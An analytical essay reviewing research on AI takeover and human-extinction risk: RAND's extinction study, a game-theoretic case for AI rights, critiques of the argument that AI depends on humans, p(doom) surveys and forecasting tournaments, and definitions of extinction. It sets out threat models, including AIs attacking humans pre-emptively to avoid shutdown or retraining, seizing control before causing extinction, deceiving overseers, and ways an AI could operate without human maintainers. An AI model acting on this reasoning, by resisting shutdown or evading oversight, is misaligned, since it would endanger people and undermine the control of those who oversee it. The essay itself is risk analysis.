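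*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the mechanisms behind gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption is questionable in a society that is losing its jobs and institutions. Mass unemployment could ruin the companies that sell to consumers, and unrest could stop the construction of data centres. Such a crisis might be terrible, but it would also give people a chance to change course.

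### Contracts between humans and machines

Kulveit and colleagues list restricting AI ownership of assets as one possible remedy. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, recommend nearly the opposite because they are more worried about violence. They consider AIs of "moderate" power, which have their own goals and might defeat humans but cannot be sure of it.

Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80%, and the state would support the company if the AI resisted. The AI therefore has reason to strike before anyone switches it off. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can attack or ignore the other. An attack by humans means switching the AI off, retraining it or controlling it completely, while an attack by AIs means permanently disempowering or destroying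 humans. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to humans and the second the payoff to AIs:

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against an aggressor. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Any payoffs ranked in the same order would lead to the same result.

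Threatening to punish an AI achieves little if it already expects to be switched off. Promising not to switch it off also achieves little, because humans might break the promise, especially if they expected the AI to become stronger later. A treaty could be broken too, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious. In their example of an ordinary sale, a buyer values goods at 6 and agrees to pay 3, while the seller values them at less. Without enforceable contracts, each does better by cheating, so each ends up with 1. If a court makes cheats pay damages and costs, cheating yields only 2, while an honest sale gives each side 3. An AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing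 time to use as it likes, and billions of such bargains could make peace more valuable than conquest.

Suppose, for illustration, that each year of trade is worth v to each side, and that both value a payoff 10% less for every year they have to wait. Trade that continues indefinitely is then worth 10v, and peace is better than attacking a peaceful opponent if

3,000 + 10v > 5,000

or v > 200. At 500 a year, peace is worth 8,000. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since 1,000 is more than nothing. Trade makes peace stable once both sides expect it, but it does not create that expectation. Law might help here, as Salib and Goldstein suggest, by giving both sides a known set of rules to coordinate on.

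If v, the value of trade, falls to 50 because humans have little left to offer, peace is worth only 3,500 and attacking is again the better choice. Salib and Goldstein reply that comparative advantage could keep human work valuable long after machines surpass people at everything. However, comparative advantage guarantees only that trade has some value, and peace in this example requires that value to exceed 200.

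In the bicycle shop example, the gain from hiring a person could be small. A machine can do her daily work for $10, so her pay and the machines' gain from hiring her can total no more than $10. If she earns $8, they gain $2. If the land and energy that keep her alive would be worth $20 a day to the machines, they would gain ten times as much by taking them, before subtracting any losses from a fight. A much stronger AI would also lose less in that fight. Salib and Goldstein accept that very powerful systems may need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from them, in which case contracts would offer people little protection.

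People could also offer things other than work, such as access to the computers they own. But an AI with property rights could save its earnings and buy its own computers. The rights that make peace attractive in the early years would then help wealth pass from humans to machines, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans lose influence when they lose that wealth.

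## Studies of whether AI could physically kill everyone

Even if neither law nor trade restrained a hostile AI, people would still have some physical protection because they are numerous and widely dispersed. Whether an AI could kill everyone depends partly on engineering and geography, which people can study without first settling what the AI's goals would be.

The best-known study is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Michael Vermeer wrote with his colleagues Lathrop and Moon for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too dispersed. They then tried to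 refute it by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear weapons, pathogens or the climate. They asked only whether an AI could kill every human, leaving no survivors, and not whether it would try.

The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because even a scenario with a one in ten chance of killing everyone, though terrifying, would not contradict it.

### From almost everyone to everyone

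A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A death rate of 99.999% would leave about 80,000 people, and 99.9999% about 8,000. Fewer than 4,000 would be left only if fewer than one person in two million survived.

These totals can make humanity's prospects look better or worse than they are. If the 800,000 were scattered evenly, a town of 50,000 would have five survivors, who might never meet anyone from the next town, but if they lived in a few communities that the disaster missed, they could carry on much as before. A population of a few thousand would not be safe either, as the fate of the Neanderthals suggests. The RAND report, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), similarly argues that a much smaller population would be far more vulnerable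 to the next natural catastrophe, even if it were large enough to recover.

Dispersal protects people best against a disaster that strikes once. Suppose that 100 isolated communities each have a 5% chance of surviving, independently of the others. The chance that all of them die is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or 0.6%. If an enemy can make three such attempts on each community, a community's chance of surviving falls to 0.05³, or about one in 8,000, and the chance that all of them die rises to nearly 99%. The numbers are invented, but they show why an intelligent enemy is more dangerous than an asteroid of the same destructive power, provided it can keep going after the first blow.

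### RAND's three threats

Vermeer and his colleagues considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war. A government could build AI into its decisions about launching weapons, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could gain control of the weapons without permission. They found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, Vermeer writes, they could not contaminate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), the researchers also considered existing safeguards strong enough "at present" to stop AI from causing any use of nuclear weapons, though this could change if governments give AI a part in the decision.

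The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health is more pessimistic than RAND about nuclear war. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, the commission assessed 17 threats and found "extinction potential" this century in two, nuclear conflict and the misuse of AI, though the accompanying editorial called both unlikely. The commission points out that famine after a nuclear war would affect every region. But such a famine could still leave survivors in each region, so this reason alone does not overturn RAND's conclusion.

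The RAND team could not determine whether a deliberate pandemic was a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves once they heard about the pandemic. An AI would have to infect these communities or kill them in some other way, probably after the people who maintained its power supply had died.

The third threat is geoengineering, the deliberate manipulation of the climate. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that someone who set out to heat the planet could in principle leave nowhere for humans to live. They called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they could not see what AI would contribute to it.

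Of the three results, one is no, one is "cannot rule it out", and one is yes in principle, though the yes may have little to do with AI. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) says the RAND researchers thought extinction threats probably should be ruled out, which is more comforting than the findings justify.

The report also lists four things an AI would need in any of the three scenarios:

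- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers

According to Vermeer, an AI that lacked any of the four would fail, but somebody might build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The probability of all four cannot exceed the probability of the least likely one. Multiplying four separate guesses would be a mistake, however, because an AI clever enough to deceive governments is also more likely to gain control of machinery. The objective does not have to come from the AI. In RAND's pathogen scenario, as the Los Angeles Times describes it, humans still oversee and carry out the attack.

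Vermeer writes that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. For geoengineering, the report's reason is that somebody would have to hide heating on such a scale from human observers. That holds while humans are in charge, but machines that had already taken over would have nobody to hide from. Their industry could then overheat the planet as a by-product, which is one of the causes of death Greenblatt considers. RAND's study did not test that case.

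### Taking control first

Critics of the study object that an AI could seize power first and cause extinction afterwards. People who seize power hardly ever do so by killing all their subjects. When German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam in May 1940, they killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI might likewise need only enough force to make resistance look hopeless, or it might manipulate people so thoroughly that they never resisted. Once in control, it could use any means to cause extinction and take as long as it liked.

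This is a good objection. An AI in control would no longer need to avoid detection, would already command the physical systems, and could return to each surviving community as often as necessary. In the example of the 100 communities, it would get many more than three attempts.

The example of Rotterdam is weaker evidence for the critics' argument than they suggest. The German army had already overrun much of the country, so the 0.01% leaves out most of the effort needed to win. Outside armies also ended German control after five years, although an AI that ruled the whole planet would face no outside army, which helps the critics' case. Control made extermination much easier, but the occupiers' aims determined whom they exterminated. The Germans murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, with the help of Dutch population registers and officials, while most other Dutch people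 survived.

The critics therefore concede much of RAND's case. They do not dispute that killing everyone in one blow would be very hard, and their argument requires humans to lose dominance (premise 4) before extinction can follow. They also don't explain why an AI that had won would want everyone dead. They say only that extinction could follow "if desired", so the motive has to come from theories of machine motives. Unlimited time does not provide one either, since an AI that had kept people alive for 10,000 years would presumably have some reason to continue.

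The critics also object that a superintelligence need not limit itself to the three methods RAND considered. It might well find others, so the study does not prove that extinction is impossible. But nobody can assess an unspecified method, so the possibility of one doesn't support any particular probability of extinction. Any such method would also have to reach the same scattered communities and leave the AI in working order.

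### Machines that depend on people

Yudkowsky has written that losing to a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. An essay from the research group AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict, and that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself, because people run the power stations and replace broken parts. Data-centre processors last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the world's most complicated supply chains, with only a few companies at each step. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers, who pass it on through years of working together.

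The essay considers several ways round this:

- **Work it out afterwards.** A very capable AI might rebuild the whole supply chain after killing everyone, but it would be staking its future on skills it had never tested.
- **Test the skills first.** This would be safer for the AI but hard to conceal. People may not notice that an AI is lying about its aims, but they would probably notice it making its own chips or maintaining its own power grid.
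- **Persuade or force people to help.** It would need the cooperation of specialists spread over many countries, which is harder than winning over a small group of its own choosing.
- **Not care about surviving.** An AI without long-term goals would not mind dying, but it would also have less reason to seize resources and kill people in the first place.

An AI might still destroy itself along with humanity, just as some murderers kill themselves as well as their victims. AI Impacts accepts this, but considers it a different danger from a machine that kills to gain power.

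A commenter on the essay complains that it overstates the obstacles because it never tries to solve them from the AI's side. One partial solution is for the AI to run on less computing power. If processors fail at random after six years on average, half fail within about four years, but one in a thousand still works after 41. An AI that could run on a thousandth of today's computing power, and could power those processors, would have four decades to rebuild an industry. It could also spare some engineers, so humans would not be extinct at least until it had learned what the engineers knew.

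An AI's dependence on humans would thus delay the danger more than rule it out. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, Gregory Stock argues that a superintelligence would have every reason to keep people, since they already work day and night to build its power stations and chip factories, and they are cheap. He also tells a story, which he does not believe himself, about how it could get rid of them. It waits a century, until robots do all the work and people have forgotten how to live without machines, and then stops providing the services that keep them alive. Stock supposes that 95% of people would die within months. That would still leave 400 million of today's eight billion, so even this story, designed to make extinction look easy, needs a separate step in which robots hunt down the last survivors.

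By late 2026, progress in AI had weakened the argument from dependence much more for knowledge work than for physical work. Machines had taken over a large share of software and research work, so engineers' knowledge was a smaller barrier than before. Factories had more than four million industrial robots, but most repeated a narrow set of movements in places that people had arranged for them. The Japanese company Fanuc has long used robots to build other robots for weeks at a time without supervision, and driverless trucks carry ore in Australian mines, but people still deliver supplies and repair what breaks. No national power grid or advanced chip factory runs without staff.

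An AI without a body can pay people to do physical work for it, so it may not need good robots to seize power. It would need good robots to keep operating after those people died.

### Which links in the chain have evidence

Sienicki and Sienicki treat a claim of extinction as a chain in which every link needs its own argument, because evidence for one link does not support the next. They warn that the order is only illustrative and that some steps may happen together. Applied to what people knew in late 2026, the chain looks like this:

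| Step | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A hazardous process begins | Strong: AI agents broke into real companies during tests |
| It has real effects | Strong on a small scale: the agents damaged Hugging Face's security |
| The effects spread widely | Weak: hundreds of agents joined one attack, but it did not grow into a global one |
| People fail to stop it | None: people discovered the incidents and paused training |
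| Civilisation suffers a catastrophe | None involving AI, though nuclear war or a pandemic could cause one |
| Preservation and recovery fail | Disputed for nuclear war, unresolved for pathogens, possible in principle for geoengineering |
| No human remains | No direct evidence, and the survivors need a further explanation |

The fourth step matters most for the near future. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would need to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. That assessment predates the summer's breaches, which are relevant to gaining access to real-world systems but not to resisting shutdown.

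Sienicki and Sienicki also give a formula that keeps the middle of the chain apart from its end. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused through AI, and Q the probability that some humans survive it. The probability of such a catastrophe followed by extinction is then

P(C) · (1 − Q)

If the catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening and a 98% chance of leaving some survivors, the chance of extinction is 0.1%. RAND's arguments about dispersal and isolation bear on the chance of survival, while incidents with AI agents bear mainly on the chance of the catastrophe. Somebody alarmed by the incidents can therefore raise their estimate of the catastrophe's likelihood a good deal without changing their estimate that some people would survive it.

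The formula leaves out extinction without such a catastrophe, so they add a second term for it. That term could cover the slow route that RAND's critics describe, if people gave up control peacefully and machines later let them die out. Sienicki and Sienicki give permanent disempowerment a separate chain. Its first step, delegation, is already happening, but there is no evidence yet for its last, the loss of every realistic way to regain control. For disempowerment to lead to extinction, there would have to be one more step, in which the machines had a reason to let humanity die out.

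In the newspaper column, Vermeer calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because they all involve critical assumptions that nobody can test. This claim is too sweeping. Although nobody can test what an all-powerful AI would do, engineers can test how long a data centre keeps running without anyone entering it, and inspectors can check whether a company's robots have begun to build and repair one another without help. Either result would show how much longer machines will need people alive.

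## Surveys and forecasts of extinction and loss of control

Vermeer calls predictions of extinction prophecies, but many researchers attach a probability to theirs, which people in the field call p(doom). Axios notes that some use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. A p(doom) of 10% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which outcomes it covers.

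Take two people, Ana and Ben, who both put the chance of an AI takeover at 20%. Ana thinks that machines in power would kill everyone in 25% of cases, which is close to Greenblatt's estimate, while Ben thinks they would do so in 95%. Their estimates of extinction by this route are

Ana: 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%

Ben: 0.20 × 0.95 = 19%

If a pollster asks Ana and Ben about "extinction or permanent disempowerment", both will say about 20% and seem to agree. Carla shares Ana's view of what machines would do but puts the chance of a takeover at 76%. Her estimate for extinction comes to 19%, the same as Ben's, so a pollster who asks only about extinction will group her with him, though she considers a takeover almost four times as likely as he does. To tell the three apart, the pollster has to ask about both takeover and extinction.

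### The AI Impacts surveys

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published its latest survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It kept 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake.

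The main question combines two outcomes. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on that survey.

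| | 2023 survey | Current survey |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | 18,459 | 19,874 |
| Replies | 2,778 | 2,052 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median answer | 5% | 10% |
| Mean answer | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The median doubled while the mean rose by only about two points. A few very high answers can raise the mean without changing the median. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. The median, in turn, can jump because people favor round numbers such as 5% and 10%. In the current survey, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% when AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question. In 2023 the share was between 41% and 51%, depending on the version, according to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. A fairly small group moving from 5% to 10% is enough to double the median,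 so researchers had probably become more worried, but not twice as worried.

The respondents answered long before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and we do not know what they would say now. AI Impacts also thinks it reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues it drew respondents from.

### What a change of wording does

In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers a narrower version of the question, about the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader version, and the mean was 19.4%, compared with 16.2%. These answers are inconsistent as probabilities, because losing control of AI is only one way it might cause that outcome. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Mentioning loss of control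 most likely gave people a story to imagine, which made the outcome seem more probable.

Questions about timing produce a much larger discrepancy. In the current survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys. I take them as a sign that most respondents don't derive their numbers from a worked-out model of the future.

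The 2023 survey also provides some evidence about extinction apart from disempowerment. Researchers assigned probabilities totaling 100% to several possible long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. IFLScience reports that 38% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10%, somewhat fewer than on the question that combined extinction with disempowerment. These answers may not isolate extinction, since researchers might also consider permanent disempowerment extremely bad.

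YouGov asked separately about loss of control and the destruction of humanity when it surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 63% thought AI was likely to advance beyond human control and 53% thought it was likely to destroy humanity. At least a tenth of the sample therefore thought the first outcome was likely but not the second.

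People often drop this distinction when they repeat the researchers' figures. Aaron Scher of MIRI described the median view in the AI Impacts survey as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). But the 10% includes futures in which everyone survives but has no influence. A researcher who shares Ana's view of what machines would do would put the chance of extinction itself at only about a quarter of that 10%.

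"Catastrophe" can mean something even further from extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Examples of such an outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For comparison, Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion in damage in 2005, and a million people is about one in 8,000 of the world's population.

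### Who answers

About nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited did not reply. The share of invited researchers who see at least a 10% risk would be about 5% instead of 51% if all the non-respondents would have answered below 10%, or about 95% if they would all have answered 10% or higher. Neither extreme is believable, but the survey alone does not rule either out. In *FAQ*, a defence of the survey method written before the current results appeared, Grace argues that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

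Self-selection can make a large difference to survey results. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave an average answer of 50.5% to a slightly reworded question from AI Impacts. People who choose to attend such an event are not typical, though the rewording may also have affected their answers.

RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. The survey was larger than AI Impacts', with more than 4,000 respondents according to Portfolio. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of disaster at 10% and still worry more about misuse or misinformation, which she sees every week.

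Averages also leave out anyone who declines to give a number. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80%, while others called it low. Some gave the reasonable answer that people know far too little to make an estimate.

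### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better estimates by making people argue. In 2022 it recruited 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events such as elections and wars, and 80 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other risks. It asked about extinction and catastrophe separately. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 humans remained, and a catastrophe meant that at least 10% of humanity died within five years. The median estimates for AI by 2100 were:

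| | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |

The AI specialists' estimate for extinction is about eight times the superforecasters'. Most of this gap comes from their catastrophe estimates, which differ by a factor of 5.6. If we divide each group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate, the superforecasters expect about 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction and the specialists 25%. This is only a rough guide to what any individual thinks, because it divides one median by another. Both groups are therefore much closer to Ana than to Ben, and they disagree mainly about how likely a catastrophe is.

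Participants exchanged arguments for four months, and the institute rewarded them for persuasive ones, but the gap between the groups hardly narrowed. In 2023 the institute tried again, having 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics debate for about two months. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

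### How the forecasts have fared

Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In one, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the specialists.

The institute now runs a standing panel that collects specific predictions about AI from experts, experienced forecasters and the public, and measures their accuracy, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. That expert expects more progress than the public does but, according to Portfolio, much less than the heads of the leading AI companies.

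People who underestimated how fast AI would improve have not necessarily underestimated the risk of extinction. They should probably raise their estimate of how soon machines could take over. But an Olympiad medal is no evidence on whether machines in power would spare people, so it gives Ana no reason to move her 25% towards Ben's 95%. The institute also found no clear relation between how well participants had predicted near-term events and how high they put the risk of extinction.

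Superforecasters earn their reputation by predicting the answers to hundreds of questions that are later settled. No one can build such a record on human extinction, because it has never happened and no one would be left to check the forecasts if it did. Humanity's survival would not tell us much about whether a 10% forecast was right, since that forecast also implies that humanity will probably survive. A survey can establish what researchers believe, how widely they disagree and whether they are becoming more worried. It is also good evidence against the claim that only a few eccentrics take the danger seriously. But the answers are no better as evidence about the danger itself than the reasons behind them, and averaging them does not remove an error that most respondents share.

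For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers gave the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, the same as in the current survey of humans. Language models learn from text that people write, including many articles about p(doom), so their answers probably repeat human estimates and don't provide independent evidence.

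### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people who build AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This statement reports his colleagues' fears and doesn't include a probability.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him, but its summary at the top changes the period to "this decade", which would end several years sooner. Hubinger's claim is far stronger than the AI Impacts median because it concerns extinction alone and has a deadline, whereas the survey's general question includes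 disempowerment and has no time limit.

Others joined in over the following days, though not all of them were talking about extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano has argued that machines might well spare humans after a takeover, so the headline attributes to him a claim he did not make in that sentence. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), by November he saw a reasonable chance of either a disaster within six months that killed very large numbers of people or the overthrow of the government, neither of which is extinction. Mother Jones adds that even most people in AI safety expect such extreme dangers to be a few years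 away.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Both appear in an interview series by the nonprofit Palisade Research. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits the sample is unrepresentative because it approached people through its own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to accept.

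People who work on AI systems have seen evidence that outsiders have not, which is a reason to listen to them. It is much less clear that they know how a superintelligence would treat humanity. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10 to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess.

In a poll of 2,100 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September, 63% saw a real risk that AI would destroy humanity. According to *Politico*, Kommersant's Russian report on the poll, 17% thought such destruction almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Respondents favoured pausing the development of advanced AI over continuing it, by 48% to 31%.

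### Why people disagree

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of such disagreements in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, on which many AI researchers and executives have appeared. They used language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions on existential risk. They then paired optimists with pessimists, most of whom had never debated each other, and sorted the points on which each pair disagreed. A "root" disagreement is one that would remain even if the pair settled all the others.

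| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes: what leads to what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts: what will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values: what is desirable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Although the guests talked mostly about present facts, they disagreed mostly about causes and the future. For example, Yann LeCun and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and hold similar views of what AI can do today. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain a failure. Yampolskiy, who has put p(doom) at 99.99%, replies that there is no second chance after an extinction.

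These percentages describe what people said on one podcast, as sorted by language models. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they did not check the comparisons between guests. The institute's debates between worried and sceptical participants had similar results, as Koçak and colleagues observe, which makes the podcast result more credible.

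Most of the arguments they catalogue concern whether people will keep control. Optimists say that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon, or that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it. Pessimists often say that technology will outpace human oversight. These arguments explain why one person puts the chance of a takeover at 1% and another at 50%, but they can't explain why Ana and Ben differ, since the two agree about takeover.

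The pessimists' most common argument, made 14 times by 12 speakers, bears on that difference. It holds that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that have no place for humans. Ben's view requires this to be true of nearly every machine that might take over, whereas Ana thinks that most would have at least some small reason to keep people alive. Koçak and colleagues did not measure how much the guests disagreed about extinction after a takeover. They suggest that research and critical tests can narrow causal disagreements. That seems right for disagreements about human control, because researchers can watch how AI agents respond to correction. Ana and Ben will find it harder to design a test for their disagreement, since any machine they could safely study would not be in power.

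## What would count as human survival

If machines were in power, keeping people alive could mean very different things. The machines might keep ten million people in a park, or scan everyone's brain and run the copies on computers. Two people could agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether humanity had survived.

### Types of extinction

The philosopher Émile Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, counts at least six types of human extinction and thinks three of them matter most in debates about AI:

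- **Terminal extinction:** *Homo sapiens* dies out and never returns.
- **Final extinction:** *Homo sapiens* dies out forever and leaves no successors.
- **Normative extinction:** humans leave successors, but these lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

Suppose a machine built to make paperclips kills everyone for the atoms in their bodies. That is terminal extinction but not final extinction, because the machine survives and counts as a successor. It is also normative extinction for anyone who thinks successors should do something more worthwhile. If people instead freely chose to have only engineered descendants of another species, the extinction would be terminal only. Torres's book *Human Extinction* adds other types, including demographic extinction, in which the population falls to zero, perhaps temporarily, and phyletic extinction, in which one species evolves into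 another.

*Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) argues that "I oppose human extinction" means nothing until the speaker explains the terms. Many philosophers use "human" very broadly. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) quotes Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who include any descendants with moral status at least comparable to ours, even non-biological ones. Nick Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. Under that definition, humanity would not be extinct if a superintelligence killed every member of our species, because the superintelligence would itself be part of humanity.

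Bostrom would not necessarily be content with that odd result. *Extinction of the human species* gives his definition of an existential risk, which covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. The paperclip machine falls under the second part. Torres claims that people who define humanity broadly do not ultimately care whether *Homo sapiens* continues to exist. That may be true of some of them, but a person can accept successors and still think it terrible to kill eight billion people to make room for them.

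In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord also counts the loss of nearly all of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe. Extinction is one of his three main types, as EA Forum's *Human extinction* notes, alongside permanent collapse and permanent dystopia. Ten billion people might live well and govern themselves on Earth for a billion years while machines take the other 100 billion or more stars in the Galaxy. Unless the machines count as humanity's heirs, humans would then have lost nearly all the potential that Ord and Bostrom have in mind. This could therefore be an existential catastrophe, even though these people would clearly have survived.

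The types of extinction leave out some bad outcomes in which humans survive. Torres imagines a new species keeping humans in pens, as people keep sheep, or at home, as people keep dogs. *Homo sapiens* would still exist, so this would not be terminal or final extinction, but hardly anyone would be satisfied with it.

### Five criteria and six cases

In *'Humanity'*, the philosopher Finneron-Burns looks for a definition of humanity that captures what people fear losing. She considers three cases. In the first, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population. In the second, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason. In the third, everyone leads a wretched life, for instance under a world tyranny. *Homo sapiens* survives each time, but she suspects this would be little comfort to people who worry about extinction. She concludes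 that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, and that it ends if any of these is lost.

This definition has an awkward consequence. A woman living under the tyranny would be surprised to learn that humanity was extinct. If a revolution freed her after 30 years, humanity would have returned from extinction during her lifetime. The examples do show that people want more than living bodies, but it is clearer to ask about the different things they want separately:

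1. **Living members.** Is any member of *Homo sapiens* alive?
2. **A self-sustaining population.** Can people raise enough children to continue without outside help? The couple in the example cannot. Estimates of the smallest viable population range from 150 to 40,000, according to Torres.
3. **Continuity of persons.** Do the people alive when the change begins live through it?
4. **Control over a shared future.** Can people together decide what happens to them, and reverse the decision later?
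5. **Continuity of values.** Do later generations care about what people care about now, or have they changed their minds for reasons of their own?

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) offers a useful test for the fourth criterion. It calls an AI system "prepotent" if the system would transform the Earth at least as much as humans have, and no group of humans could stop or reverse this even if all its members suddenly agreed to. The assumption of agreement matters because people today often fail to stop things they could stop if they agreed, and in those cases they have not lost control.

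Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system misaligned only if humans cannot survive it. By this definition, a machine that kept everyone in comfortable cages would not be misaligned. They set the threshold at survival because it is relatively easy to agree on, but say other thresholds might make sense in other contexts.

The criteria give different answers in six cases:

- **A protected reservation.** Ten million people run their own towns and farms in a region that machines have set aside and could take back.
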